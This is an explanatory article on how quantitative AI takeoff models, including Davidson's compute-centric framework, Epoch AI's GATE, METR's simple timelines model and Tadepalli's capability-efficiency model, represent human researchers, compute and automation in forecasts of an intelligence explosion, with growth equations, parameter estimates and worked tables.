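# Human research labor in quantitative AI takeoff models and scenario forecasts

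## How forecasters model AI progress as the product of researchers and compute

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing part of human cognitive work to far exceeding people at all of it. Forecasters place its start and end at different points. Davidson's 2023 Open Philanthropy report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100 percent. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses milestones, including the Automated Coder (an AI that could replace a lab's entire coding staff) and superintelligence.

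The speed of takeoff depends largely on a feedback loop. AI research is cognitive work, so AI that is good at cognitive work can help produce its own successor. The computer scientist I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine smarter than any person could design an even smarter one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The loop is already partly in place. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that leading AI companies use their own best models to build better ones, often before releasing them.

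People still do part of this work. Toner and colleagues divide it roughly between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide how to allocate computing power, and research engineers, who write code, monitor runs and fix what breaks. As long as people do any of it, the overall pace depends on how many of them there are and how well AI can substitute for them. Forecasters must assume something about both to estimate how long takeoff will last, even if they assume only that human researchers stop mattering as soon as it begins.

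Forecasters express these assumptions as equations, most of them from the economics of growth. This adds more transparency than precision. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the numbers in its model and that the rest are intuitive guesses, but readers can see and change those guesses.

### The growth equation

Most of these models contain some version of one equation:

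dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The equation goes back to *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). Many growth models of the time implied that a larger research effort would permanently speed up growth, and Jones argued that the record of industrialized economies contradicted them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the equation to AI research in the form above.

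A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. For AI, A usually means software efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level, so A doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the compute. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The constant δ only converts units.

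R is research effort. In the simplest version it is a head count of researchers.

The exponent λ is the parallel-labor penalty. If λ were 1, doubling the research staff would double the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies speed by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and doubling the speed takes four times the staff. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from ordinary production. Two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Extra researchers help only to the extent that a lab can split the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

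The last symbol, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, δR^λ A^(−β). When β is above zero, the same staff delivers a smaller percentage improvement as the technology advances. If β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same research effort yields. With λ = 0.5, the lab then needs four times the effort to restore the old rate.

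Researchers can discover each good idea only once, so progress gets harder as the easier ideas are used up. Tadepalli mentions two of the easier gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. Other industries show the same pattern. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of chip density, required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

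If research effort R grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of technology A settles at λ/β times that rate. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, A then doubles each time R quadruples. If R stops growing, A keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate from past data than either number alone because, as Tadepalli notes, the level of technology has no natural units. The value λ = 0.5 is therefore a convenient illustration here, not a measurement.

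A constant λ above zero also implies that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress, which Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, finds implausible. A robot factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many engineers work on it, because improvements require successive rounds of building and testing. Trammell proposes a ceiling on usable research effort that rises only as the tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. The objection probably changes little for a lab that grows from 1,000 people to 2,000. It matters more if AI multiplies the research workforce by thousands, a range in which nobody has data on λ. Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably bring a technological explosion, but argues that the timing cannot be determined from the usual evidence.

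### When labor can replace compute

AI research needs both researchers and compute, so a model has to combine the two into a single R. The combination depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by about σ percent.

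Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula, in which σ stays constant:

R = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labor, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. A formula like this in the growth equation is a research production function, which converts labor and compute into a rate of AI progress.

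At σ = 0 the inputs are perfect complements, like trucks and drivers, so the scarcer one limits output and a surplus of the other adds nothing. At σ = 1 the formula reduces to K^γ L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas form, and a 1 percent increase in labor always has the same percentage effect, whatever the ratio of the inputs. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

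For example, suppose a lab with γ = 0.5 starts with one unit of compute and one of labor, so that R = 1. Its compute stays fixed while its labor grows.

| σ | Case | R with 2 times the labor | R with 100 times the labor | R with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 1.41 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | Substitutes | 1.46 | 30 | No limit |

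Whether σ is 0.5 or 2 makes little difference when labor doubles, but when labor increases a hundredfold, the results differ by a factor of 15. A forecaster therefore needs a careful estimate of σ to model a large influx of AI workers onto a fixed stock of chips, but not to model a lab's ordinary hiring. The evidence on σ is weak. Whitfill and Wu estimate it to be well above 1 in one version of their model and near zero in another.

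These figures do not include the parallel-labor penalty. The 1.41 in the Cobb-Douglas row reflects only the fixed supply of compute. With λ = 0.5 as well, doubling the staff at fixed compute multiplies the rate of progress by only 1.19.

The same formula can combine research tasks instead of labor and compute. Tadepalli uses it this way and sets σ between tasks below 1, so the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. When two forecasters quote a value for σ, one may therefore mean σ between labor and compute and the other σ between tasks.

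### Training, experiments and AI workers

Compute has three main uses in these takeoff models. Training compute creates new AI models. Experiment compute tests research ideas, mostly by training and measuring smaller or unreleased models. Inference compute runs existing models, including those that work as AI researchers. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so unless a lab buys more chips, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas.

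The final training runs that produce released models account for a small part of spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with 9.6 percent going to final training runs. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The shares of computation may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Outsiders know the split only roughly. For their estimate of σ, Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024.

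Inference compute matters most for the feedback loop, because it determines how many AI workers a lab can run. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can fully replace a human researcher and write total research labor as

L = H + A·K_inf/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute and c is the compute that one AI worker requires when A = 1. Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 500 AI workers. Its research labor is 1,500. If better software then doubles A, the same chips run 1,000 AI workers and research labor rises to 2,000, without a single hire or a single new chip.

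Forecasters often combine hardware and software into one quantity, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In Davidson's example, one calculation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Davidson applies the term to training, while Tadepalli applies it to inference and measures it in researcher-equivalents.

### What one more researcher is worth

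The marginal product of a researcher is the extra research output from adding one more, with everything else held fixed. It can be much smaller than the average output per researcher. If research effort consists of staff alone and λ = 0.5, the latest hire adds half as much as the average colleague, even if they are equally able, because more of the new person's work overlaps with what others are doing.

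A lab would rationally pay a researcher at most their marginal product multiplied by the money value of that output to the lab. It keeps hiring until the value the next researcher would add equals their salary. Pay can stay below this ceiling where researchers have few other offers.

How much another researcher adds to R also depends on compute. In the Cobb-Douglas case with γ = 0.5, a lab that quadruples its research compute without hiring anyone doubles the amount that one more researcher would add. If researchers and compute are perfect complements, another researcher adds a great deal when chips stand idle but nothing when the chips are already fully in use. AI workers can lower the marginal product of human researchers where they do the same tasks, and raise it where people do what AI cannot.

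Whitfill and Wu connect σ to budgets by assuming that a lab chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. If chips get cheaper and researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a lab with σ = 0.5 buys 1.41 times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute falls by about 29 percent relative to its payroll. With σ = 2, it buys four times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute doubles relative to payroll. Cheaper compute can therefore raise or lower researchers' share of the budget, depending on σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), whose main model has σ = 1, similarly cautions that the best investment plan might spend more on scientists if they are harder to replace with compute than the model assumes.

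In principle, forecasters could use hiring data to help judge which model is right. Toner and colleagues suggest watching for a lab that lays off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists, a sign that it expects to automate engineering soon but not science. They warn that this sign may come late, since AI could sideline employees before a company changes whom it hires and fires.

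### Four roles for human researchers

Forecasters who share these tools disagree about what human researchers do during takeoff. Some treat human labor as a growing input. In Davidson's model, research staff and spending on chips both rise each year while AI takes over more of the tasks. The effects of hiring and automation multiply, so if new staff double the research input and AI doubles it again, the total is four times as large.

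Human labor can also be the bottleneck. Tadepalli holds the number of researchers fixed and lets the share of tasks that only humans can do shrink. People concentrate on the tasks that remain, and those tasks limit progress however many AI workers the lab can run. Participants in a workshop described by Toner and colleagues disagreed about whether this limit would last. Some expected AI to clear each obstacle soon after reaching it. The workshop report also describes an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

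Another group of models uses human researchers only as a starting point. These models start from the day when AI can do all AI research, and are used to forecast whether a software intelligence explosion follows, meaning self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. In the example of the lab with 1,000 human researchers and 500 AI workers, ten doublings of A would bring the AI workers to 512,000, and people would make up 0.2 percent of the research workforce. Human labor still affects the forecast because λ and β are estimated from data on years when people did the research.

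Finally, people can manage AI workers, as in narrative scenarios such as *AI 2027*. They contribute mainly research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. A manager with good taste raises the value of each experiment, which a head count does not capture. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over coding first and research taste later, so in its model human coders are no longer needed while human researchers still choose the experiments. Those researchers become obsolete once AI matches the best human researchers' taste.

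## Human researchers as a growing input: the compute-centric takeoff model and GATE

Much of today's takeoff modeling goes back to Davidson's 2023 report. Bio Anchors, an earlier framework for forecasting when AI would match human professionals, assumed that algorithms improve at a steady pace. Davidson instead made the pace depend on how much research people do and how much of it AI takes over.

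At each small time step, the simulation multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent on the largest training run. The product is the effective compute of that run, which determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. AI then does those tasks in the wider economy and in research on software and chips. Faster research improves software and makes computation cheaper, and a richer economy spends more on training, so the next step begins with a larger training run.

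Davidson defines takeoff as the period between when AI could "readily" automate 20 percent of tasks and when it could readily automate 100 percent. AI could readily automate a task if organizations that made it a priority could profitably adapt their work to AI within a year, and if there were enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. Slow adoption therefore does not lengthen takeoff by this definition, except where it slows AI research itself.

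Davidson guesses that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations and training AI to do 20 percent of them would take 10^32, a gap of four orders of magnitude. The evidence for the size of this gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more jumps of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two. Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible.

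Dividing the gap by the speed of progress gives the length of takeoff. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson uses a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude and a speed of 1.3 per year, so takeoff lasts about three years. Better algorithms account for 0.8 of the 1.3, more than higher spending and cheaper compute combined.

The full simulation gives a similar result. With Davidson's best guesses and no AI help in research or the economy, takeoff lasts about 12 years. AI automation shortens it to about five years. Across 10,000 runs with varied assumptions, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

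### How fast human research grows

In Davidson's model, human research grows at one rate until the world "wakes up" to AI's economic potential and at a higher rate afterward. The wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, worth roughly $3 trillion a year.

| Assumption | Software research | Hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of human input before wake-up | 20% | 4% |
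| Yearly growth after wake-up | 25% | 17% |
| Doubling time after wake-up | 2.8 years | 4.1 years |
| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research | 1.25 | 5.2 |

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* explains these rates. There was no direct count of AI researchers, so Davidson used estimates by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted researchers publishing in three fields and weighted them by average scientific pay in their countries. Between 2012 and 2020, research input by this measure grew 20 percent a year in computer vision, 36 percent in language processing and 42 percent in machine learning on graphs. Davidson suspected that the true rates were lower and used the lowest of the three. Davidson raised the rate to 25 percent after wake-up, judging that huge demand would speed up the growth of a field that was still fairly small, and would be surprised by a rate below 15 or above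 40 percent.

For hardware, Davidson relied on analogies to US civilian research spending, which grew 17 percent a year from 1950 to 1966, and to research spending at the chip designer Nvidia, which grew 19 percent a year from 2016 to 2021. Davidson expected the chip industry to recruit from finance, physics and materials science.

These rates measure spending more directly than they measure people. Davidson intends them to represent research input adjusted for quality, but measures it in inflation-adjusted dollars. If every country doubled its scientists' pay without training any new ones, the data would show twice as much research.

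Faster hiring also takes time to have an effect, because progress in the model depends on all research done so far. If hardware research suddenly began growing at 17 percent a year, chips would take more than ten years to reach the matching rate of improvement. Most of the benefit would come too late for a three-year takeoff.

The wake-up makes little difference for software. Over three years, human research input grows by a factor of 2.1 at 25 percent a year, compared with 1.8 at the earlier rate of 20 percent. Davidson's list of the seven assumptions that matter most for the length of takeoff includes the parallel-labor penalty, ranked third, but not the growth of research staff.

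### How human and AI labor combine

Automation has a larger effect. Davidson treats research as a set of tasks that complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution σ of about two-thirds. Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks. People then move to the remaining tasks, and each of those gets 1/(1−x) times as much human labor. If AI only matches that output on its own tasks, total research input rises by the same factor. If AI workers are unlimited, the gain reaches its maximum:

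maximum gain = 1/(1−x)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at two-thirds, the exponent is 3. Automating 20 percent of tasks therefore multiplies research input by 1.25 to 1.95, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters by 4 to 64. The upper figures depend heavily on σ, for which Davidson had only weakly relevant evidence. Limited compute for experiments can further slow software research.

The effects of hiring and automation multiply, so if human input has doubled by the time AI does half the tasks, total input is 4 to 16 times its starting level. Hiring matters most early on. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that automation begins to rival growth in human input as a source of faster software progress when AI does about 25 percent of tasks, or somewhat later if bottlenecks are included.

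AI research may reach that point before the rest of the economy. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI to have automated 20 to 40 percent of cognitive tasks in AI research by the time it can readily automate 20 percent across the economy. That automation would make AI research about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

By the end of takeoff, the number of human researchers hardly matters. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that about 20,000 skilled people worked on AI software, by guessing that the worldwide total was 20 times DeepMind's 1,000 employees. Under assumptions Davidson considers conservative, the first AI able to do all cognitive tasks could run as 100 million AI researchers. Some later models, such as Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, start after AI has fully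 automated AI research.

### GATE: research as a budget

Epoch AI, which had programmed Davidson's simulation, later built a model of the world economy called *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025). An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, other capital, hardware research and software research to maximize the long-run value of consumption. The planner spends more on research when it expects research to pay off, whereas Davidson set the growth of research spending in advance.

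Software efficiency S follows the growth equation common to most takeoff models, with dollars in place of researchers:

(dS/dt)/S = θ S^(−φ) I^λ

I is yearly spending on software research, while θ and φ replace δ and β. *GATE* has no separate quantity for researchers. Epoch AI used total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labor, and suggests lowering λ for anyone who expects human researchers to be a bottleneck.

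The default λ of 0.14 already includes an assumption about how much research labor money can buy. Epoch AI uses an exponent of 0.4 on research labor, estimated from the development of the chess program Stockfish. It multiplies this by 0.35, the assumed percentage rise in research labor when spending rises 1 percent. Doubling the budget therefore adds only 27 percent to research labor and 10 percent to the speed of software progress. A tenfold budget gives about 2.2 times the labor and 1.4 times the speed.

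This makes spending much less effective than in Davidson's model. If research spending grows 25 percent a year, Davidson's figures imply that software efficiency grows about 31 percent a year. With *GATE*'s defaults, the growth rate of software efficiency starts at 70 percent, chosen to match recent progress, but falls toward 11 percent if spending keeps growing 25 percent a year.

GATE models automation in the wider economy much as Davidson's model does. Its default settings imply a gap of about six orders of magnitude between the first new automation and full automation, compared with four in Davidson's model. Within an automated task, one AI worker can replace one human worker, but the tasks complement one another (σ is about 0.6), so the tasks that only people can do limit total output.

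The strength of this limit depends on whether people can change jobs. By default, workers move freely from automated tasks to the others, but an alternative setting assumes that nobody moves. With half of all tasks automated and unlimited AI workers, the economy's effective labor input rises 5.8-fold if workers move freely and 2.9-fold if they don't move. Epoch AI acknowledges that both settings are extremes and that reality would fall somewhere in between, because people would have to retrain and search for jobs.

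None of this applies to the people who do AI research, because *GATE* has no research tasks for AI to automate. In the model, AI speeds up research only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. A dollar also buys the same amount of research whether it pays a person or runs an AI. This is a significant weakness for forecasting takeoff. If research money went to AI workers, the supply of research labor could respond to spending far more strongly than the 0.35 assumed for people.

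Adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly, apply to chips and other physical capital. They rise especially steeply for chips because a new chip factory takes about two years to build. Research has no adjustment costs, so the planner can multiply the research budget immediately. Because λ is low, most of the extra money achieves little, but the new labor it buys starts contributing at once.

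### Where the new researchers come from

Both models leave out the training of researchers. In Davidson's model, researchers join at a set rate and move immediately to whichever tasks AI cannot yet do. Epoch AI's GATE converts money into research labor at a fixed rate. Both models count a new researcher's work the same as an experienced one's, and neither represents differences in talent.

A lab can raise its budget faster than it can find and train good people. Davidson makes this objection in the companion post and notes that new researchers may take years to contribute at the cutting edge, especially in hardware. Once they can contribute, the parallel-labor penalty still limits how much they add.

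The historical evidence in the *Takeoff speeds report* is mixed. The chipmaker TSMC increased its staff by about 8 percent a year between 2009 and 2020, while its revenue grew 14 percent a year between 2011 and 2021. But scientists can change fields quickly. The number of papers on COVID-19 rose nearly a hundredfold between January and June 2020, though Davidson doubted that the new authors contributed nearly as much as existing experts. He had similar doubts about the data on AI researchers, since weighting authors by average national pay doesn't account for newcomers being mostly young.

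The objection weakens the forecast of when takeoff begins more than the forecast of how long it lasts. If the human research input to software did not grow at all during a three-year takeoff, it would end at a little under half the level Davidson assumes, but automating three-quarters of tasks would still multiply it at least fourfold. Before takeoff, automation cannot make up for slow hiring in this way.

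Delays in moving people between tasks could matter more. Davidson notes that they are a serious problem if AI replaces whole jobs, because those workers need new roles, but matter less if AI takes over part of each job and people continue with the rest. Davidson's personal estimates allow for takeoff to last about 30 percent longer than in the simulation, partly because of such delays.

### Assumptions that events have overtaken

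Investment took off sooner than Davidson expected. In 2023 Davidson put AI investment in the tens of billions of dollars a year. In *GATE*, Epoch AI estimates that major AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the cost of the largest training run rises from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, which would put it near $45 million in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $480 million on final training runs that year. That sum may cover several models, but the difference is still large. Unless AI could already do 6 percent of the world's cognitive work by then, the surge in investment began before AI reached the model's threshold for it.

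Software has also improved faster than Davidson assumed. He assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, or about sevenfold in seven years, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison shows a 700-fold gain. Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. Davidson deliberately chose a slower rate for progress toward AI that can do everything than for progress on a fixed test. Even so, the evidence supports the faster end of his range, and a faster rate makes takeoff earlier and shorter.

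The default research budget in *GATE* was too small from the start. Epoch AI assumed 50,000 researchers worldwide at $100,000 each, or $5 billion a year, because it considered human effort the main driver of better algorithms. OpenAI alone spent about that much on research and development compute in 2024. *GATE* also models research only as a budget, so it cannot represent the direct contribution AI now makes to AI development.

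## Human researchers as the bottleneck on tasks AI cannot yet do

In Davidson's model, people move to the tasks that AI cannot do, but the workforce also keeps growing through hiring. Other forecasters focus on the shift to those tasks, so progress in their models depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do them.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest version comes from computer science. Amdahl's law, from 1967, describes how adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it N times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

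1 / ((1−f) + f/N)

If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI does its share instantly, the remaining tenth takes humans as long as before, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10 times. In general, the limit is 1/(1−f), where f is the share of the work AI does. This limit rises slowly at first and then steeply. Going from no automation to 50 percent doubles it, and so does going from 98 to 99 percent.

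A lab can reach the same limit by moving researchers displaced by AI to the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model, but only if they are useful there. For example, a programmer who no longer needs to write code has to be good at another task, such as choosing experiments.

Davidson's formula for the maximum gain reduces to 1/(1−f), where f is the share of tasks automated, when tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (σ = 0). At 90 percent automation, the maximum gain is 10 times if σ is zero and 1,000 times if σ is two-thirds, the value Davidson uses. A forecast that AI will do 90 percent of AI research therefore implies little about speed without a value for σ.

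### METR's simple timelines model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a forecast built on Amdahl's law in February 2026. Its author, Thomas Kwa, wanted a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has eight. Its main equation is

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

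S is software efficiency, C is compute, and L is the number of human researchers. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and compute speed up progress, and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. People work only on tasks AI cannot do, so each of those tasks gets L/(1−f) of human labor. Kwa assumes AI does its tasks much faster than people would, so AI's work never holds up progress.

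The automated share of research tasks, f, follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 for f to rise from 50 to 73 percent. Near the top of the curve, each doubling of effective compute removes a constant fraction of the remaining human work, so f approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. At the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50 to 99 percent takes about 500,000 times as much effective compute. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, with software efficiency growing fivefold and compute 2.6-fold. At that pace, going from 50 to 99 percent takes about five years.

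Kwa assumes that AI could do 25 to 50 percent of AI research tasks in January 2026, which makes human labor 1.33 to 2 times as productive. Kwa also assumes that the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10 percent a year. The model's median date for 99 percent automation is late 2032 in the introduction but mid-2032 in the detailed findings. In the model, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

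Concentrating people on the remaining tasks accounts for surprisingly little of that increase. α is about 0.21 at the middle of Kwa's ranges, so giving each remaining task 100 times as much labor makes progress only about 2.6 times as fast. Kwa found that growth in compute raises research output more than growth in labor does.

METR's model took about 15 hours to build and write up, and Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact date. The model probably cannot be tested against the past, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Three assumptions are deliberately conservative: tasks cannot substitute for one another, AI never automates everything, and capabilities do not grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs do. The Cobb-Douglas combination of labor and compute, by contrast, makes automation arrive sooner. The model does not treat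 research taste as a separate skill, so Kwa considers it a forecast of when AI can do the research, not of the takeoff that follows.

β and the amount of effective compute needed for each step in automation have the most effect on the predicted date of 99 percent automation. Both would have to be unfavorable to delay it past 2036. Although the inputs are guesses, Kwa draws the strong conclusion that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

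### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, asks whether AI progress can keep accelerating if a lab never hires another researcher or buys another chip. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, distinguishes improvements in capability, the share f of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount AI can produce on those tasks with one unit of compute. The distinction matters because many copies of a weak AI, like many weak researchers, may never equal one great researcher.

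The lab has L human researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI workers. Multiplying the chips by efficiency gives X, the number of human researchers that the AI workers could match on the tasks they can do. X is what Tadepalli means by effective compute. The lab assigns people and AI to tasks so as to get the most research done. Proposition 1 gives the result, which Tadepalli calls research capacity:

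R = [f^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)), if f ≤ X/(L+X)

R = L + X, if f is larger

In the first case, people do only the tasks that AI cannot do. As f rises, the weight in the formula shifts from people to AI. In the second case, AI can do so many tasks that it has little labor for each one. Some researchers then return to tasks that AI could do, and total labor is the sum of human and AI labor. The formula also determines the marginal product of a human researcher, and therefore what a lab would pay for one.

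For example, take a lab with 1,000 researchers and σ = 0.5. The table gives its research capacity, measured in human researchers.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor equal to 10,000 people | 100,000 people | 1 million people | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,640 | 3,960 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 11,000 | 55,200 | 92,500 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 11,000 | 101,000 | 926,000 | 10 million |

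Large gains in research capacity require both more AI labor and a larger share of tasks that AI can do. When AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labor adds only 10 percent to research capacity, because people cannot keep up on the other half. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent adds almost nothing if AI labor is equivalent to only 10,000 people.

### How progress can explode while human tasks remain

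Tadepalli turns this into two conditions for a software intelligence explosion. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in the level of technology A raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ percent. An explosion then requires both

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than pays for the next. Capability returns measure the same thing for the research capacity a lab would have with unlimited AI labor, which is Davidson's maximum gain multiplied by the number of researchers:

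maximum research capacity = L/(1−f)^(1/(1−σ))

If capability returns are too low, AI becomes extremely productive at the tasks it can do, but the tasks only humans can do increasingly limit overall progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If efficiency returns are too low, AI can do more and more kinds of work, but there is too little AI labor to do it all. Rapid improvement in either capability or efficiency cannot make up for slow improvement in the other.

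In this model, some tasks always require humans, because the share of tasks AI can do, f = 1 − A^(−μ), stays below 1 however advanced the technology (A) becomes. An explosion is still possible because the same 1,000 people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. When the human-only share falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, and the maximum amount of research rises at least tenfold without any hiring. Progress accelerates if the human-only share shrinks faster than ideas get harder to find.

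Tadepalli argues that explosive growth depends on the speed of automation, not on full automation, the condition earlier economists had emphasized. Researchers can measure that speed long before automation is complete. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise concludes, from indirect evidence, that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

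The number of human researchers, L, appears in neither condition, so in this model a one-time increase or cut in staff does not change whether an explosion happens. A lab that doubles its staff does double the maximum at every level of capability, and so reaches each level sooner.

### From time horizons to returns

The exponents in the two conditions are hard to measure separately, but if past growth was steady, each condition reduces to a ratio of growth rates, with the growth of research labor in the denominator. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a continuous rate of 0.86. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, a rate of 0.92. Efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

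Capability is harder to estimate because there is no public list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 task categories but has published only aggregate results. Tadepalli instead uses time horizons, which METR calculates from tests on software and research tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is expected to complete half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model can work.

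Using its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole record. Tadepalli starts the calculation from the faster rate and attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. Tadepalli separates out software's share because a software intelligence explosion does not rely on additional chips.

To convert longer horizons into automated work, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution. Under this distribution, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human-only work. The lengths of METR's own tasks imply a fraction of about 60 percent. If people still do half of all research, two doublings would cut their share to 8 percent. Finally, Tadepalli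 takes σ = 0.61 from *GATE*.

The estimates, with uncertainty from 200,000 simulations, are as follows.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Under the main estimates, doubling cumulative research effort shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do by a factor of 2.5 and raises the maximum research capacity about 11-fold. Efficiency grows only 2.1-fold, barely more than the required doubling. Low efficiency returns alone prevent an explosion in 37 percent of simulations, and low capability returns alone in 7 percent. If these estimates are right, the tasks left to people slow AI research at any given moment but are unlikely to prevent an explosion.

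Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations cover only the range of published evidence. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency growth. The 0.92 figure is based on four estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produces an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

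### How the assumptions hold up

METR's simple model gives a very different result when staff and chips are fixed. Its version of the capability condition is α > β/x, where x is the percentage by which the human-only share shrinks for a 1 percent rise in software efficiency near full automation. Even with the most favorable values in Kwa's ranges (α = 0.35, x = 0.67 and β = 0.3), α would have to exceed 0.45, so the condition fails throughout those ranges.

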